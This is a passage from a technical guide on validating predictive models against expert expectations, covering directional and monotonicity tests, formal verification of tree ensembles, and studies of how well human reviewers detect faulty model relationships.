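Accuracy had hidden this because the ineligible applicants in the ordinary data failed 4.1 conditions on average. A network could reject nearly all of them without using age or distance, and any program that applied only four of the six conditions could reach 98.95% accuracy. Randomly chosen cases would also have made a poor directional test, since lowering the age of someone who already fails three other conditions should not change the result.

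The networks could learn both conditions, and did so when Steging and colleagues tried a simpler benefit with only those two conditions and no irrelevant inputs. On the full problem, training data in which each ineligible person failed exactly one condition improved the result considerably, with little loss of accuracy, but some errors remained.

The team then tested networks on a real set of rules, the Dutch law on when people must repair damage they have caused. The law has ten yes-or-no inputs and so 1,024 possible cases. Networks with three hidden layers, trained on 500 examples that covered about a third of the possible cases, were right 98.2% of the time on ordinary test data. On a set built to test whether the act could be attributed to the person, they scored 91.5%, where always answering "yes" would have scored 87.5%. All of the errors were on cases where the act could not be attributed.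 Steging and colleagues report that the networks got 87.5% of those cases wrong, but the 91.5% accuracy implies about 68%.

This method needs rules that determine the correct answer, so it suits checking legal eligibility better than predicting default risk. A lender can still use part of it by testing applicants so close to the approval threshold that one more missed payment should change the decision.

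### The 2026 audit of choice models

Some expectations concern the ratio between a model's responses to two inputs. For example, a traveller who will pay 10 francs to save half an hour values time at 20 francs an hour. Any model that predicts travel choices from price and journey time implies such a value, and experts can judge whether it is plausible.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees*, tested this along with two simpler expectations. The standard choice model, called the multinomial logit, gives each option k a score Vₖ, which is a weighted sum of its price, travel time and other attributes. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

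Pₖ = exp(Vₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

where the sum covers the available options. If the developers force the weight on price to be negative, raising an option's price always makes it less likely.

The team compared this model with TabPFN and Mitra, which are tabular foundation models. Developers train such a network in advance on a wide range of tables, and it then predicts new rows from example rows supplied with them. There were three datasets:

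- **Swissmetro:** 10,719 survey answers about intercity trips by rail, car or the proposed Swissmetro line.
- **London:** 81,086 real trips on foot, by bicycle, by public transport or by car.
- **Wearables:** 6,362 survey choices by 728 people among three internet-connected devices, which differed in price, functions and security label.

All three measures in the audit need only the model's predictions.

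**Response to price.** The researchers raised one option's price by 1% of the range seen in the data and checked whether its probability fell.

**Trade-off ratio.** For travel, this is the value of time:

value of time = (change in Pₖ per extra hour) / (change in Pₖ per extra franc)

If an extra hour lowers the probability by 0.30 and an extra franc lowers it by 0.005, the model implies that an hour is worth 0.30 / 0.005 = 60 francs. For a desirable product feature, the same ratio with a minus sign gives the amount people would pay for it.

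Some people in the Swissmetro survey did not have every option available. The researchers averaged the probability that each model gave to these unavailable options.

The results for the first two measures follow. The logit's 100% is guaranteed by its design.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Correct response to price | Implied value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro | Logit | 63.6% | 100% | 91.6 francs an hour |
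| | TabPFN | 76.2% | 96.4% | 72.5 francs an hour |
| | Mitra | 77.7% | Not reported | Not reported |
| London | Logit | 70.8% | 100% | £19.8 an hour (public transport), £39.0 (driving) |
| | Mitra | 74.2% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Wearables | Logit | 62.8% | 100% | $42.3 (functions), $15.1 (label) |
| | TabPFN | 67.0% | 40.8% | −$10.5 (functions), −$8.8 (label) |
| | Mitra | 67.1% | 45.6% | $0.0 (functions), −$0.1 (label) |

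TabPFN has no London results because the dataset was too large for it.

The foundation models were more accurate on every dataset. On Swissmetro, though, much of the advantage came from testing on people who also had answers in the training data. When the researchers tested on new people, Mitra's lead over the logit shrank from 14.1 points to 5.0, and TabPFN's from 12.6 to 7.7.

On the wearables data, both foundation models responded correctly to price on fewer than half of the rows. TabPFN's negative values imply that people would pay to avoid useful functions. Mitra's values near zero are inconclusive, because a 1% change in a yes-or-no input is too small for the computer's arithmetic to register. When the researchers flipped those inputs instead, they got small values, from −$0.13 to $0.59.

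The price measure counts a tiny movement in the wrong direction the same as a large one, so the percentages alone don't show how much the failures matter. The researchers tested this separately by raising each option's price by 10% and adding up the predicted choices to get its market share. In 4 of the 14 combinations of model and option, the foundation model predicted that the price rise would increase demand.

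| Foundation model and option | Change in share, logit | Change in share, foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| Mitra, driving in London | −0.29 points | +0.98 points |
| Mitra, first wearable | −4.78 points | +2.97 points |
| Mitra, third wearable | −3.50 points | +2.60 points |
| TabPFN, first wearable | −4.78 points | +4.37 points |

A company that relied on TabPFN would have expected to gain customers by charging more for the first device. TabPFN's shares for the other two devices fell by an average of 1.95 and 0.27 points, which is the right direction, so someone who checked only those two averages would have found nothing wrong.

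The third measure found much smaller errors. Across 253 test rows with an unavailable option, TabPFN gave that option an average probability of 0.06% and Mitra 0.2%. Setting these probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest removed these errors without affecting accuracy.

Wang and colleagues then built an adapter to combine the two kinds of model. They fit the logit first and freeze its weights. They then train a small network that takes the foundation model's predicted probabilities, q, and adds a correction to each score:

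Vₖ = logit score + gₖ(q)

When a price changes, q stays at its original value, so the response to price comes entirely from the logit and always has the right sign. On new people, the adapter was 1.5 to 6.8 points more accurate than the logit and at most 1.0 point less accurate than the foundation model.

However, the guarantee holds only if q stays fixed when the price changes. When the researchers recalculated q at the new price, the wrong response for driving in London returned in 8 of 10 training runs. A transport company that enters a new fare and reruns the whole system would recalculate q, so a validator should test the system the way the company will use it. The adapter also keeps the logit's value of time, even if that value is wrong.

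### What a sample without failures shows

Suppose a validator tests 300 independently chosen applicants and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If a model fails on 1% of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 randomly chosen cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A validator who finds no failures in 300 such cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, finding no failures in n cases puts the rate below about 3/n at the same confidence level, so showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a failure.

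If there are failures, the validator should report a range for the failure rate. Six failures in 300 cases is a rate of 2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%, so that sample can't show whether the model meets a limit of 2%.

The cases have to be independent. Ten changes to each of 30 applicants make 300 tests, but if the model behaves oddly for one applicant, it may fail all ten of that applicant's tests. Wang and colleagues had the same problem with people who answered several survey questions, so in their tests on new people they calculated uncertainty by resampling people or households rather than individual answers. The result also applies only to the population the cases were sampled from.

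None of this limits how bad the worst case can be. For the few applicants who fail the test, the predicted risk might move the wrong way by 0.3 points or by 40. If one applicant in 10,000 triggers a violation, a sample of 300 will include no violations 97% of the time, but a lender with 200,000 applications a year will receive about 20 from such applicants.

### Searching for the worst violation

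To find rare failures, a validator can have a program look for them. Inouye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Dependence Plots*, score each curve by its distance from the nearest curve that meets the expectation:

violation = min over h of ∫ [f(t) − h(t)]² dt

Here f(t) is the model's prediction as an input moves along its range, and h can be any curve that satisfies the expectation, such as one that never falls. Isotonic regression, a standard method, finds the closest such curve. For example, if the predictions at four points are 1, 3, 2 and 4, the nearest sequence that never falls is 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4, and the squared differences add up to 0.5. A program can calculate this score for thousands of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves and show the validator the worst one.

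The search can also change several inputs together, such as loan amount and age. It starts with the single input that has the worst curve, then tries adding others and keeps each change that raises the score. In one test it found a direction with a score of 0.0016, while the worst of 10,000 random directions scored 0.0007. On artificial models whose worst direction the researchers knew, it succeeded in at least 97% of trials.

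The method was tested on German loan data with a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network, all about 62% accurate. Among 100 random applicants, the worst curves for the two tree models were nearly monotonic, but the neural network's worst curve was far from monotonic. PD and ICE plots chosen in the usual way, by how much the curve varies, did not reveal this difference.

An unrestricted search may find cases that could never occur, such as a person with a high income who also receives social security benefits. Inouye and colleagues therefore estimate how common each combination of inputs is in the training data and can exclude the rarest. Their score can also miss a narrow spike, which may add very little to the sum of squared distances along the whole curve.

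Sharma and Wehrheim instead train a decision tree to imitate the model. They then use a solver (a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions) to find a pair of cases on which the tree breaks the expectation, and try that pair on the real model. If the real model meets the expectation, they use its outputs to improve the tree and search again.

They compared the solver-guided search with two methods that generate pairs at random, using 90 models trained with nine algorithms on ten datasets. The solver-guided search found violations in 68 models, and the random methods found them in 58 and 42. It was also the only method to find violations in two models whose training software was supposed to guarantee monotonic predictions. But it missed violations in nine models where a random method found them, mostly because the tree imitated the model poorly, so it makes sense to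 run both kinds of search.

### Proving that there are no violations

A search that finds no violations doesn't prove that a model has none, but for some models formal verification can. A model built from decision trees divides all possible inputs into a finite number of boxes and gives the same prediction everywhere within a box. A validator can translate the trees into logical conditions and use a solver to look for an input that breaks the expectation. The solver either returns a counterexample or proves that none exists within the stated range.

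*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) applied this to models that predict where an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. The data covered 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand, with four inputs: groundwater depth, slope, strength of shaking, and distance to the nearest free edge, such as a river bank. A model with 100 boosted trees was 82.5% accurate but violated all four of Kumar's written expectations.

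One expectation was that the model should not class a site as likely to slide if it was more than 2.5 km from an edge and had shaking below 0.35 g. Kumar first tested a grid of 200 values for each input, which took 1.6 billion predictions and about three minutes, and found no violation. The solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The violations lay on almost flat ground, in a strip only 5 metres wide that fell between the grid points.

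Another expectation was that sites with groundwater deeper than 5 metres would not slide, but the model gave a site with groundwater at 5.65 metres a 91% chance of sliding. The Shapley attributions for this prediction ranked groundwater last of the four inputs, so an engineer reading them would probably have thought the prediction reasonable.

To check that stronger shaking never lowers the risk, the solver has to compare two copies of the model, which took 480 seconds for a version trained to be monotonic. Kumar found that checking the 100 trees separately took only 0.6 seconds. If no tree's prediction falls as shaking increases, their sum can't fall either. A model that fails this check may still comply, because rises in other trees may outweigh a fall in one. The version trained to be monotonic passed but violated the other three expectations, which concern the level of the prediction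 rather than its direction.

Solvers can also look for sudden jumps in a model's predictions as an input changes, even when experts don't expect that input to push the prediction in a particular direction. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines a glitch as three nearby values of one input for which the prediction drops and then rises, or rises and then drops. The researchers found glitches in almost every tree model they examined. In one that predicts whether a breast lump is malignant, the predicted risk briefly fell sharply as the cells became more deformed, and three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

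Scale is the main limit. Chandra and colleagues prove that finding glitches is NP-complete even for trees only four levels deep, so no known method is fast on every large model. In practice, their tool could usually check models with up to 1,000 trees, eight levels and hundreds of inputs in about an hour and a half. When they searched for the largest glitch in each of 15 models, the tool ran out of time on five, though it can still report the largest glitch found by then. Kumar's slowest check, on a generalized additive model with pair terms, took 22 minutes with only four inputs.

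Neural networks are harder to check. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), checking that a network is monotonic is exactly as difficult as certifying its robustness, which means proving that small changes to an input can't change the result. The same solvers work for both, and they suit networks made of straight-line pieces. Networks built from smooth S-shaped functions are harder still, so existing tools either exclude them or finish some checks without an answer.

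All of these proofs require access to the model's internals. An outside validator who can only submit cases and read predictions would have to use something like Kumar's grid, which needs about 10²³ predictions for ten inputs. There are more efficient ways to choose the cases, but *Black-box Methods for Restoring Monotonicity* (2020) proves a limit on a related task. Any method that makes an arbitrary model monotonic using only its predictions can need a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A validator who needs a proof should therefore ask for the model file.

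A solver's counterexample may be a case that will never occur. The validator should first run it through the real model to check for a translation error, then consider whether it could occur in use. Only four of the Christchurch sites were that far from an edge with such weak shaking, and none of them had slid. Restricting the solver to input combinations close to the real data avoids many irrelevant counterexamples, but the proof then covers only those combinations.

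## How well reviewers recognise a wrong relationship

Solvers and directional tests can check only the expectations someone has written down. People can find other faults only by noticing something wrong in a curve or an explanation. Researchers have tested how often people notice by giving them models with known faults.

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the experiments closest to a real review. The researchers observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Each received a model, trained on US census data from 1994, that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Six saw the curves of a generalized additive model (GAM), and five saw SHAP plots of boosted trees. The researchers had built typical problems into the data and the tasks, and asked a question about each problem.

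| Problem | Found by (of 11) |
|---|---|
| The data are from 1994, so the model may not work today | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified cases are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Age is set to 38 for 10% of the high earners | 4 |
| Education appears twice, in two forms | 3 |
| Working hours are cut into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| One type of employer appears under three names | 1 |

Participants found about 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though the researchers gave credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing. They still rated their understanding of the plots highly, at 5.6 out of 7. They would probably have found fewer problems if nobody had directed them to the right plots.

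### Accepting a plausible story

The changed ages imitate the common mistake of filling in missing values with the average. They made the predicted chance of a high income jump at exactly 38, although nothing special happens to people's pay at that age. One participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that it agreed with the plot, and reported the highest possible confidence. The test could not have exposed the mistake, because the data contained it too.

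Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw displays with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were about as willing to deploy it as the others. Few people in either group wrote down any suspicion, and only 18.3% of all participants rated the model as unready. One participant who saw a rearranged display attributed a prediction of high income to the individual's education, job, marriage and race, and added that this "makes actual sense". More experienced participants were less likely to accept the rearranged displays.

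An experiment in *From Residuals to Reasons* (Rezaei and Krishnan, 2026) also used scrambled names. The paper's system uses language models to study a model's worst errors and write a correction, consisting of a formula and an explanation in words. One task was to predict from a test-tube mixture's ingredients how much protein it would produce. When the researchers scrambled the ingredients' names, the system once explained its formula as a synergy between NAD and spermidine, two substances that help cells make protein, but the columns with those names held two other ingredients. The corrections written with scrambled names still raised the share of variation that the model explained from 41% to 49%, so the improved accuracy did not reveal that the explanation was wrong.

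Two people and three language models judged 100 corrections written with scrambled names. The people flagged 80 as inconsistent with the true ingredients, while the language models each flagged between 55 and 69. Neither person was a domain expert, so the result is weak evidence of how well a biochemist would do.

It also doesn't show that people are better at this than language models. Scrambled names do not always produce a wrong explanation. In an earlier set of five runs, they did so only three times. If the same proportion applied to the 100 corrections, 60 would be wrong, and at least 20 of the raters' 80 flags would be false alarms. That would be at least half of the 40 acceptable corrections. Five runs are far too few to establish the true proportion, and Rezaei and Krishnan do not report how often the raters flagged acceptable corrections. They accept that the raters may "over-flag"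 and regard this as the safer kind of error.

### Trusting a display because it exists

Some of Kaur and colleagues' participants trusted the plots because the software was popular. One did not fully understand the SHAP values but assumed the tool showed them for a reason. Another said that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, July 2026) tested whether irrelevant information increases trust in a model. The model in the study predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam, which is required to practise law. It predicts that every Black man will fail and that everyone else will pass. The researchers recruited 83 people online, showed each of them eight candidates with the model's predictions, and asked which candidates would pass. Three groups saw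 different amounts of information, all of it true. The first saw each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had built the model. The second also saw accuracy figures. The third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates.

The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two. They also trusted it more than the first group did, and were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. In the first group, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem involving race or gender, and fewer did in the groups with more information. Nobody worked out the full rule. The model's accuracy was 93.7%, lower than the 94.8% that a model predicting a pass for everyone would have scored.

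These reviewers were members of the public who saw only eight cases, and the researchers had deliberately left out anything that would reveal how the model used race. A directional test would have revealed this immediately, because changing a Black man's recorded race changes the prediction from fail to pass.

### Overload

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 members of the public, that tested whether people find errors more easily in a simple model whose workings they can see. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that was a weighted sum of either two or eight inputs. Only some participants could see the weights, but all saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions.

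The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overestimated the price of a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment. In the first experiment, people who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who could not. The second experiment, with lower prices, had the same result. People who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, and their own price estimates had the largest errors.

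The other two experiments suggest remedies. In the third, participants estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and those who later saw the weights corrected the error as well as those who didn't. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved their estimates and essentially removed the disadvantage of seeing the weights. The researchers attribute that disadvantage to the numbers distracting people from the apartment itself. These participants were using a model to make estimates, not reviewing one, but the third experiment still supports asking experts for their expectations before they see any curves.

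Complicated curves also take more effort to read. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, asked 57 people how much mental effort it took to read 144 curves. The number of peaks and troughs in a curve explained 86.4% of the variation in the ratings. The study measured perceived effort, and people may not make more mistakes on curves that feel harder. Even so, a reviewer with 60 jagged curves has good reason to split the work over several sessions.

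### Rejecting a true but unfamiliar pattern

Reviewers can also reject a correct relationship because it surprises them, though there is less evidence for this. *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which 12 doctors at a German university hospital reviewed eight plots from a model that predicts death in intensive care. A team that included doctors had chosen four plots that fitted medical knowledge and four that contradicted it.

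The doctors could read the plots fairly well. They answered 83% of yes-or-no questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and their typical confidence rating was "Certain". But they agreed on which plots should stay in the model only about as much as chance would produce. Their agreement was 0.01 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.10), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The researchers had expected low agreement because they let the doctors decide how strict to be. Some doctors kept most of the plots and said they would treat the predictions with caution. Others kept only plots that matched what they already knew, which would mean rejecting every true surprise. The study can't show how many true patterns the doctors rejected, because nobody knew which of the four surprising plots were true. The plots also lacked uncertainty bands and a histogram of the patients, which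 could have helped the doctors distinguish a real effect from noise. Reviewers in an actual check need a written rule for how much evidence it takes to keep or remove a curve.

### Evidence that explanations help

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model that identifies dog breeds. About half had trained a model before. Some saw a sound model, while others saw a faulty one that relied on an irrelevant signal the researchers had added to the training images. The researchers warned some participants that such signals might be present. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the predictions. The table shows the median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

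| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Map of influential pixels | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked unless people knew what to look for, and that even then only the concept scores did. That is right if "worked" means that people rejected the faulty model. The explanations did make people more doubtful, but usually not enough to reject it. Among people who had received no warning, those who saw no explanation rated both models at 4, while those who saw pixel maps or concept scores rated the faulty one a point lower. One drawback of the warning was that it lowered the rating of the sound model in two of the four rows.

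*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds to this study with a computed measure and argues that some explanations may be able to reveal a fault nobody suspected. Even if an explanation does reveal such a fault, people may not notice it.

Recent medical studies find small benefits from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The last increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

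*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for eight clinicians who chose insulin doses for 40 patients. Their average error, measured against a panel of specialists, was 1.14 units without help, 1.01 with a recommended dose, and 0.89 with the dose and an explanation. Again, adding the explanation made no significant difference compared with the recommendation alone. The clinicians' confidence rose at each step, from 7.18 to 7.79 to 8.49 out of 10.

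For another ten cases, the researchers secretly shuffled the explanations so that they contradicted medical knowledge. The benefit then shrank and sometimes turned into harm, especially for junior doctors. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a related result for image classifiers, in which people who saw uninformative explanations were worse at predicting the classifier's decisions than people who saw none.

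The type of display also affects how well people read a model. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people read GAM curves more accurately and with less effort than SHAP plots, and the GAM group was more sceptical of the model when the names were scrambled. Expert readers can learn a lot from such displays. GAM curves revealed the problems with chronic lung disease and chest pain in the pneumonia model, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose their unusual apartments by looking at the weight on bathrooms.

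### Measuring a review panel

Participants in several of these studies were confident while missing faults, so an organisation can't judge its reviewers by how sure they feel. It can measure them by planting known faults among sound curves:

1. Collect sound curves, either from simulated data with a known formula or for relationships that rest on strong evidence. Include some that are true but surprising, such as a U-shaped curve for age.
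2. Create faulty curves by damaging the training data and retraining, as Kaur and colleagues did with age. Use realistic faults, such as a reversed direction, a spike at a code for missing values, or an input that stands in for a forbidden one.
3. Mix the curves and don't tell the reviewers how many are faulty. Give them the same written expectations, histograms and time per curve as in a normal review.
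4. Ask each reviewer to mark every curve as sound or faulty and to say what is wrong. A vague suspicion should not count as finding the fault.
5. Let the panel discuss the curves and decide together, then score both the individual and the joint answers.

The sound curves are needed because a panel could otherwise find every fault by flagging every curve. Statisticians have used a similar design for residual plots, which show a model's errors. *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models* (2024) draws on an experiment with 7,974 responses to 1,152 sets of 20 plots. Most sets contained one real plot and 19 that showed only random noise. In 24 sets the real plot was extremely obvious, to check that people were paying attention, and 36 sets contained only noise. Researchers have also tested auditors of language models by planting a flaw in a model.

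Suppose a panel reviews 20 planted faults and 60 sound curves, with these invented results.

| | Curves | Flagged | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | 20 | 16 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| Sound curves | 60 | 6 | 10% | 5% to 20% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works well for small samples:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of curves and z is 1.96. With 20 faults, the panel's true detection rate could be little better than a coin toss or above 90%. Finding 80 of 100 would narrow the interval to between 71% and 87%. Five reviewers who each judge the same 20 faults do not provide 100 independent results, since a difficult fault is likely to defeat several of them.

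At these two rates, if a model has 60 curves and three are wrong, this panel will on average flag 2.4 of the wrong ones and 5.7 of the sound ones, so only about 30% of its flags will be real faults. Each flag should therefore start an investigation, because removing a curve on the basis of a flag alone would usually be a mistake. If the panel finds or misses each fault independently, the chance that it misses at least one of the three is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

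The overall rate doesn't show which kinds of wrong relationship the panel misses. For example, the panel might have found all ten relationships with a reversed direction but only six of ten inputs that stand in for forbidden ones. The organisation should then add a reviewer who knows the law and the data, or write directional tests for those inputs.

Adding reviewers helps less with faults that few people recognise. If Kaur and colleagues had picked three of their 11 data scientists at random, the chance of including someone who noticed the problem with age would have been 79%. One person noticed that the same employer type appeared under three names, so the chance for that fault would have been 27%. If any one reviewer can flag a curve, adding reviewers also adds false alarms.

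Reviewers who know they are being tested probably look harder than usual. A lender can reduce this effect by adding a few planted curves to ordinary reviews. Someone outside the panel needs to keep a list of the planted curves and remove them before anyone makes a decision about the model.

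## Finding out whether the model, the data or the expectation is wrong

A mismatch can come from the model, the data or the expectation, and one set of hospital records can contain several kinds. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) trained a model on the records of 24,508 intensive care patients and extracted 126 rules, each describing a group of patients. Fifteen clinicians saw the typical measurements of each group, but not its death rate, and judged how its risk of death compared with the average. The researchers ranked the groups by the clinicians' judgements and by actual death rate, then investigated the largest disagreements.

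In some cases the data were at fault. Clinicians expected a very low responsiveness score to mean great danger, but the database recorded the lowest possible score for every patient on a breathing tube because staff could not assess them. Among patients with low scores, 28% of those without a tube died, against 19% of those with one. The clinicians' expectations were wrong for high urea and bilirubin in the blood. They underestimated the danger, although earlier research had linked both to death.

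The following order puts quick calculations before questions that need experts or new data.

| Check | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Count the cases and outcomes behind that part of the curve | There are few of either | Noise |
| 2. Retrain with other random seeds and samples | The mismatch comes and goes | The model: the data do not determine the relationship |
| 3. Compare partial dependence (PD) with accumulated local effects (ALE) | Only the PD curve shows the mismatch | The model: odd predictions for unrealistic cases |
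| 4. Move correlated inputs together | Their joint effect is as expected | The model: training split a shared effect arbitrarily, or one input corrects another |
| 5. Look for leaked outcomes and codes for missing values | The mismatch disappears without the suspect field or cases | The data: faulty records |
| 6. Ask what decisions or treatments shaped the data | The mismatch appears where a treatment or policy begins | The data: correct for prediction, perhaps wrong for action |
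| 7. Look for the relationship in independent evidence | It holds there too | The expectation |

A mismatch can have two causes at the same time, so the validator should keep checking after finding one. The exception is an expectation based on logical necessity. When a model fails to meet one, the developers usually go straight to the code.

### Few cases and unstable models

Suppose predicted default risk drops sharply above an income of 300,000, where the experts expected it to level off at about 4%. The training data contain 40 applicants above that income, none of whom defaulted. If their true risk were 4%, the chance of seeing no defaults would be 0.96⁴⁰, or about 20%, so the drop could easily be noise. With 400 applicants and no defaults, the chance would be about one in 12 million, and noise would no longer be a reasonable explanation.

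Retraining with a new random seed shows whether an arbitrary detail of training produced the mismatch. Retraining on random resamples of the cases also shows whether the mismatch depends on a few cases. Some researchers compare the models in a Rashomon set, a collection of different models that are all nearly as accurate as the best one. The tool in *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) compares the chosen model's three most important inputs with the three that most of the other models rank highest. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) averages the PD curves of the whole set and adds an interval for the average. A validator should also plot each model's curve, because opposite effects can cancel out across models just as they can across cases.

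*Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) treats agreement across such a set of models as strong evidence that an effect comes from the phenomenon and not from one model. Agreement does make an accident of training unlikely, but models that learn from the same records can all learn the same error. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) measured the misleading patterns in the pneumonia data: the odds of death were more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain, 20% lower with asthma and 18% lower with chronic lung disease. These patterns did not depend on the type of model.

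### Why equally accurate additive models show different curves

Suppose two inputs are always equal in the training data. These three models then make identical predictions for every case:

2·x1

2·x2

5·x1 − 3·x2

The third model breaks the expectation that raising x2 never lowers the prediction, and no held-out score could reveal this. But if the validator raises both inputs by 1, all three predictions rise by 2, which is why the fourth check moves correlated inputs as a group. If the joint effect is right but the separate curves change from one retraining to the next, the data can't show which input is responsible for the effect.

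The same problem arises with curved relationships. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, explain that if some curve h₁(x1) is nearly equal to another curve h₂(x2) throughout the data, then for any number Δ

s₁(x1) + s₂(x2) ≈ [s₁(x1) + Δ·h₁(x1)] + [s₂(x2) − Δ·h₂(x2)]

Training could return either pair of curves. In one simulation, the outcome depended directly on three inputs. Replacing one of them with another input that caused it raised the typical error only from 0.528 to 0.539, about as much as the error varied between runs. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing experts several models instead of one. In *Consensus of state of the art mortality prediction models*, Jones, Deligianni and colleagues (2023) used health records for 380,000 people around Glasgow and found that their models agreed much more closely about which inputs mattered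 once they took correlated inputs into account.

The fitting method also affects the curves that a generalized additive model (GAM) learns. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared several methods. On data about 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, race strongly affected the predicted risk of reoffending under a method that builds smooth curves, but had little or no effect under one that updates only the most useful input at each step. The two models had similar AUCs (0.743 and 0.745). The second method tends to leave out an input when others carry the same information, so a flat curve for race does not show that predictions are unrelated to race.

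Fitting a smooth curve can obscure a sudden change in risk, and methods built from decision trees can produce a sudden change that isn't real. On intensive care data, the tree-based curve for blood pressure dipped near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues attribute the dips to doctors using these values as thresholds for stronger treatment. But when they kept the real patients' measurements and generated new outcomes from a smooth curve, the tree-based methods still produced a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. The treatment explanation may be right, but some of the pattern could come from the fitting method.

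A validator can test any suspicious curve by generating outcomes from a model that meets the expectation, retraining on them, and checking whether the new curve still departs from the expectation. If it does, the original mismatch is weak evidence against the expectation.

The third check, comparing PD with ALE, doesn't help with a purely additive model because its two curves have the same shape. For other models, a mismatch with expectations that appears in both curves usually involves realistic cases, so the validator should examine the data next.

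### Suppressor variables

A model can give a large weight to an input that has no relationship with the outcome. Suppose a clinic weighs patients in their clothes and also records the weight of the clothes. Heavy clothes do not cause diabetes, and in this example people with and without diabetes dress alike. But body weight does matter, and

body weight = scale reading − weight of clothes

A good model will subtract the weight of the clothes from the scale reading, because at any given reading, heavier clothes mean a lighter patient. Statisticians call an input like clothing weight a suppressor variable, because it removes noise from another input. An expert who wrote "clothing has no effect" was right that clothing doesn't affect the disease, but it should still affect this model's prediction.

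Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the best possible model for a simple case of this kind. One input contains the signal plus noise, and the other contains only related noise. If c is the correlation between the two noises, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, then

weight of suppressor / weight of informative input = −c·s₁/s₂

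With c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5, the ratio is about −1.01, so the suppressor, which looks useless, gets a weight slightly larger in magnitude than the informative input's. PD curves, the usual Shapley attributions and permutation importance all give the suppressor some importance, but its marginal plot is flat.

To check whether an input is a suppressor, the validator can plot the outcome against that input alone, then retrain the model without it. A flat plot and a loss of accuracy together suggest that it is. Two real effects that cancel can produce the same results, so someone who knows the measurements should say what the input corrects and whether the correction will last. For example, if the clinic buys a scale that automatically subtracts the weight of clothing, the old model will subtract it twice.

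### Leaked outcomes and codes for missing values

An outcome leaks into an input when the training data contain information that nobody has at the time of the prediction. Suppose a lender's software resets the count of missed payments to zero when an account goes to debt collectors. In data extracted later, many defaulters will appear to have missed no payments, and the model may learn that missed payments lower the risk of default. Held-out data from the same extract contain the same fault, so the validator should compare the values in the training table with those stored on the date of each lending decision.

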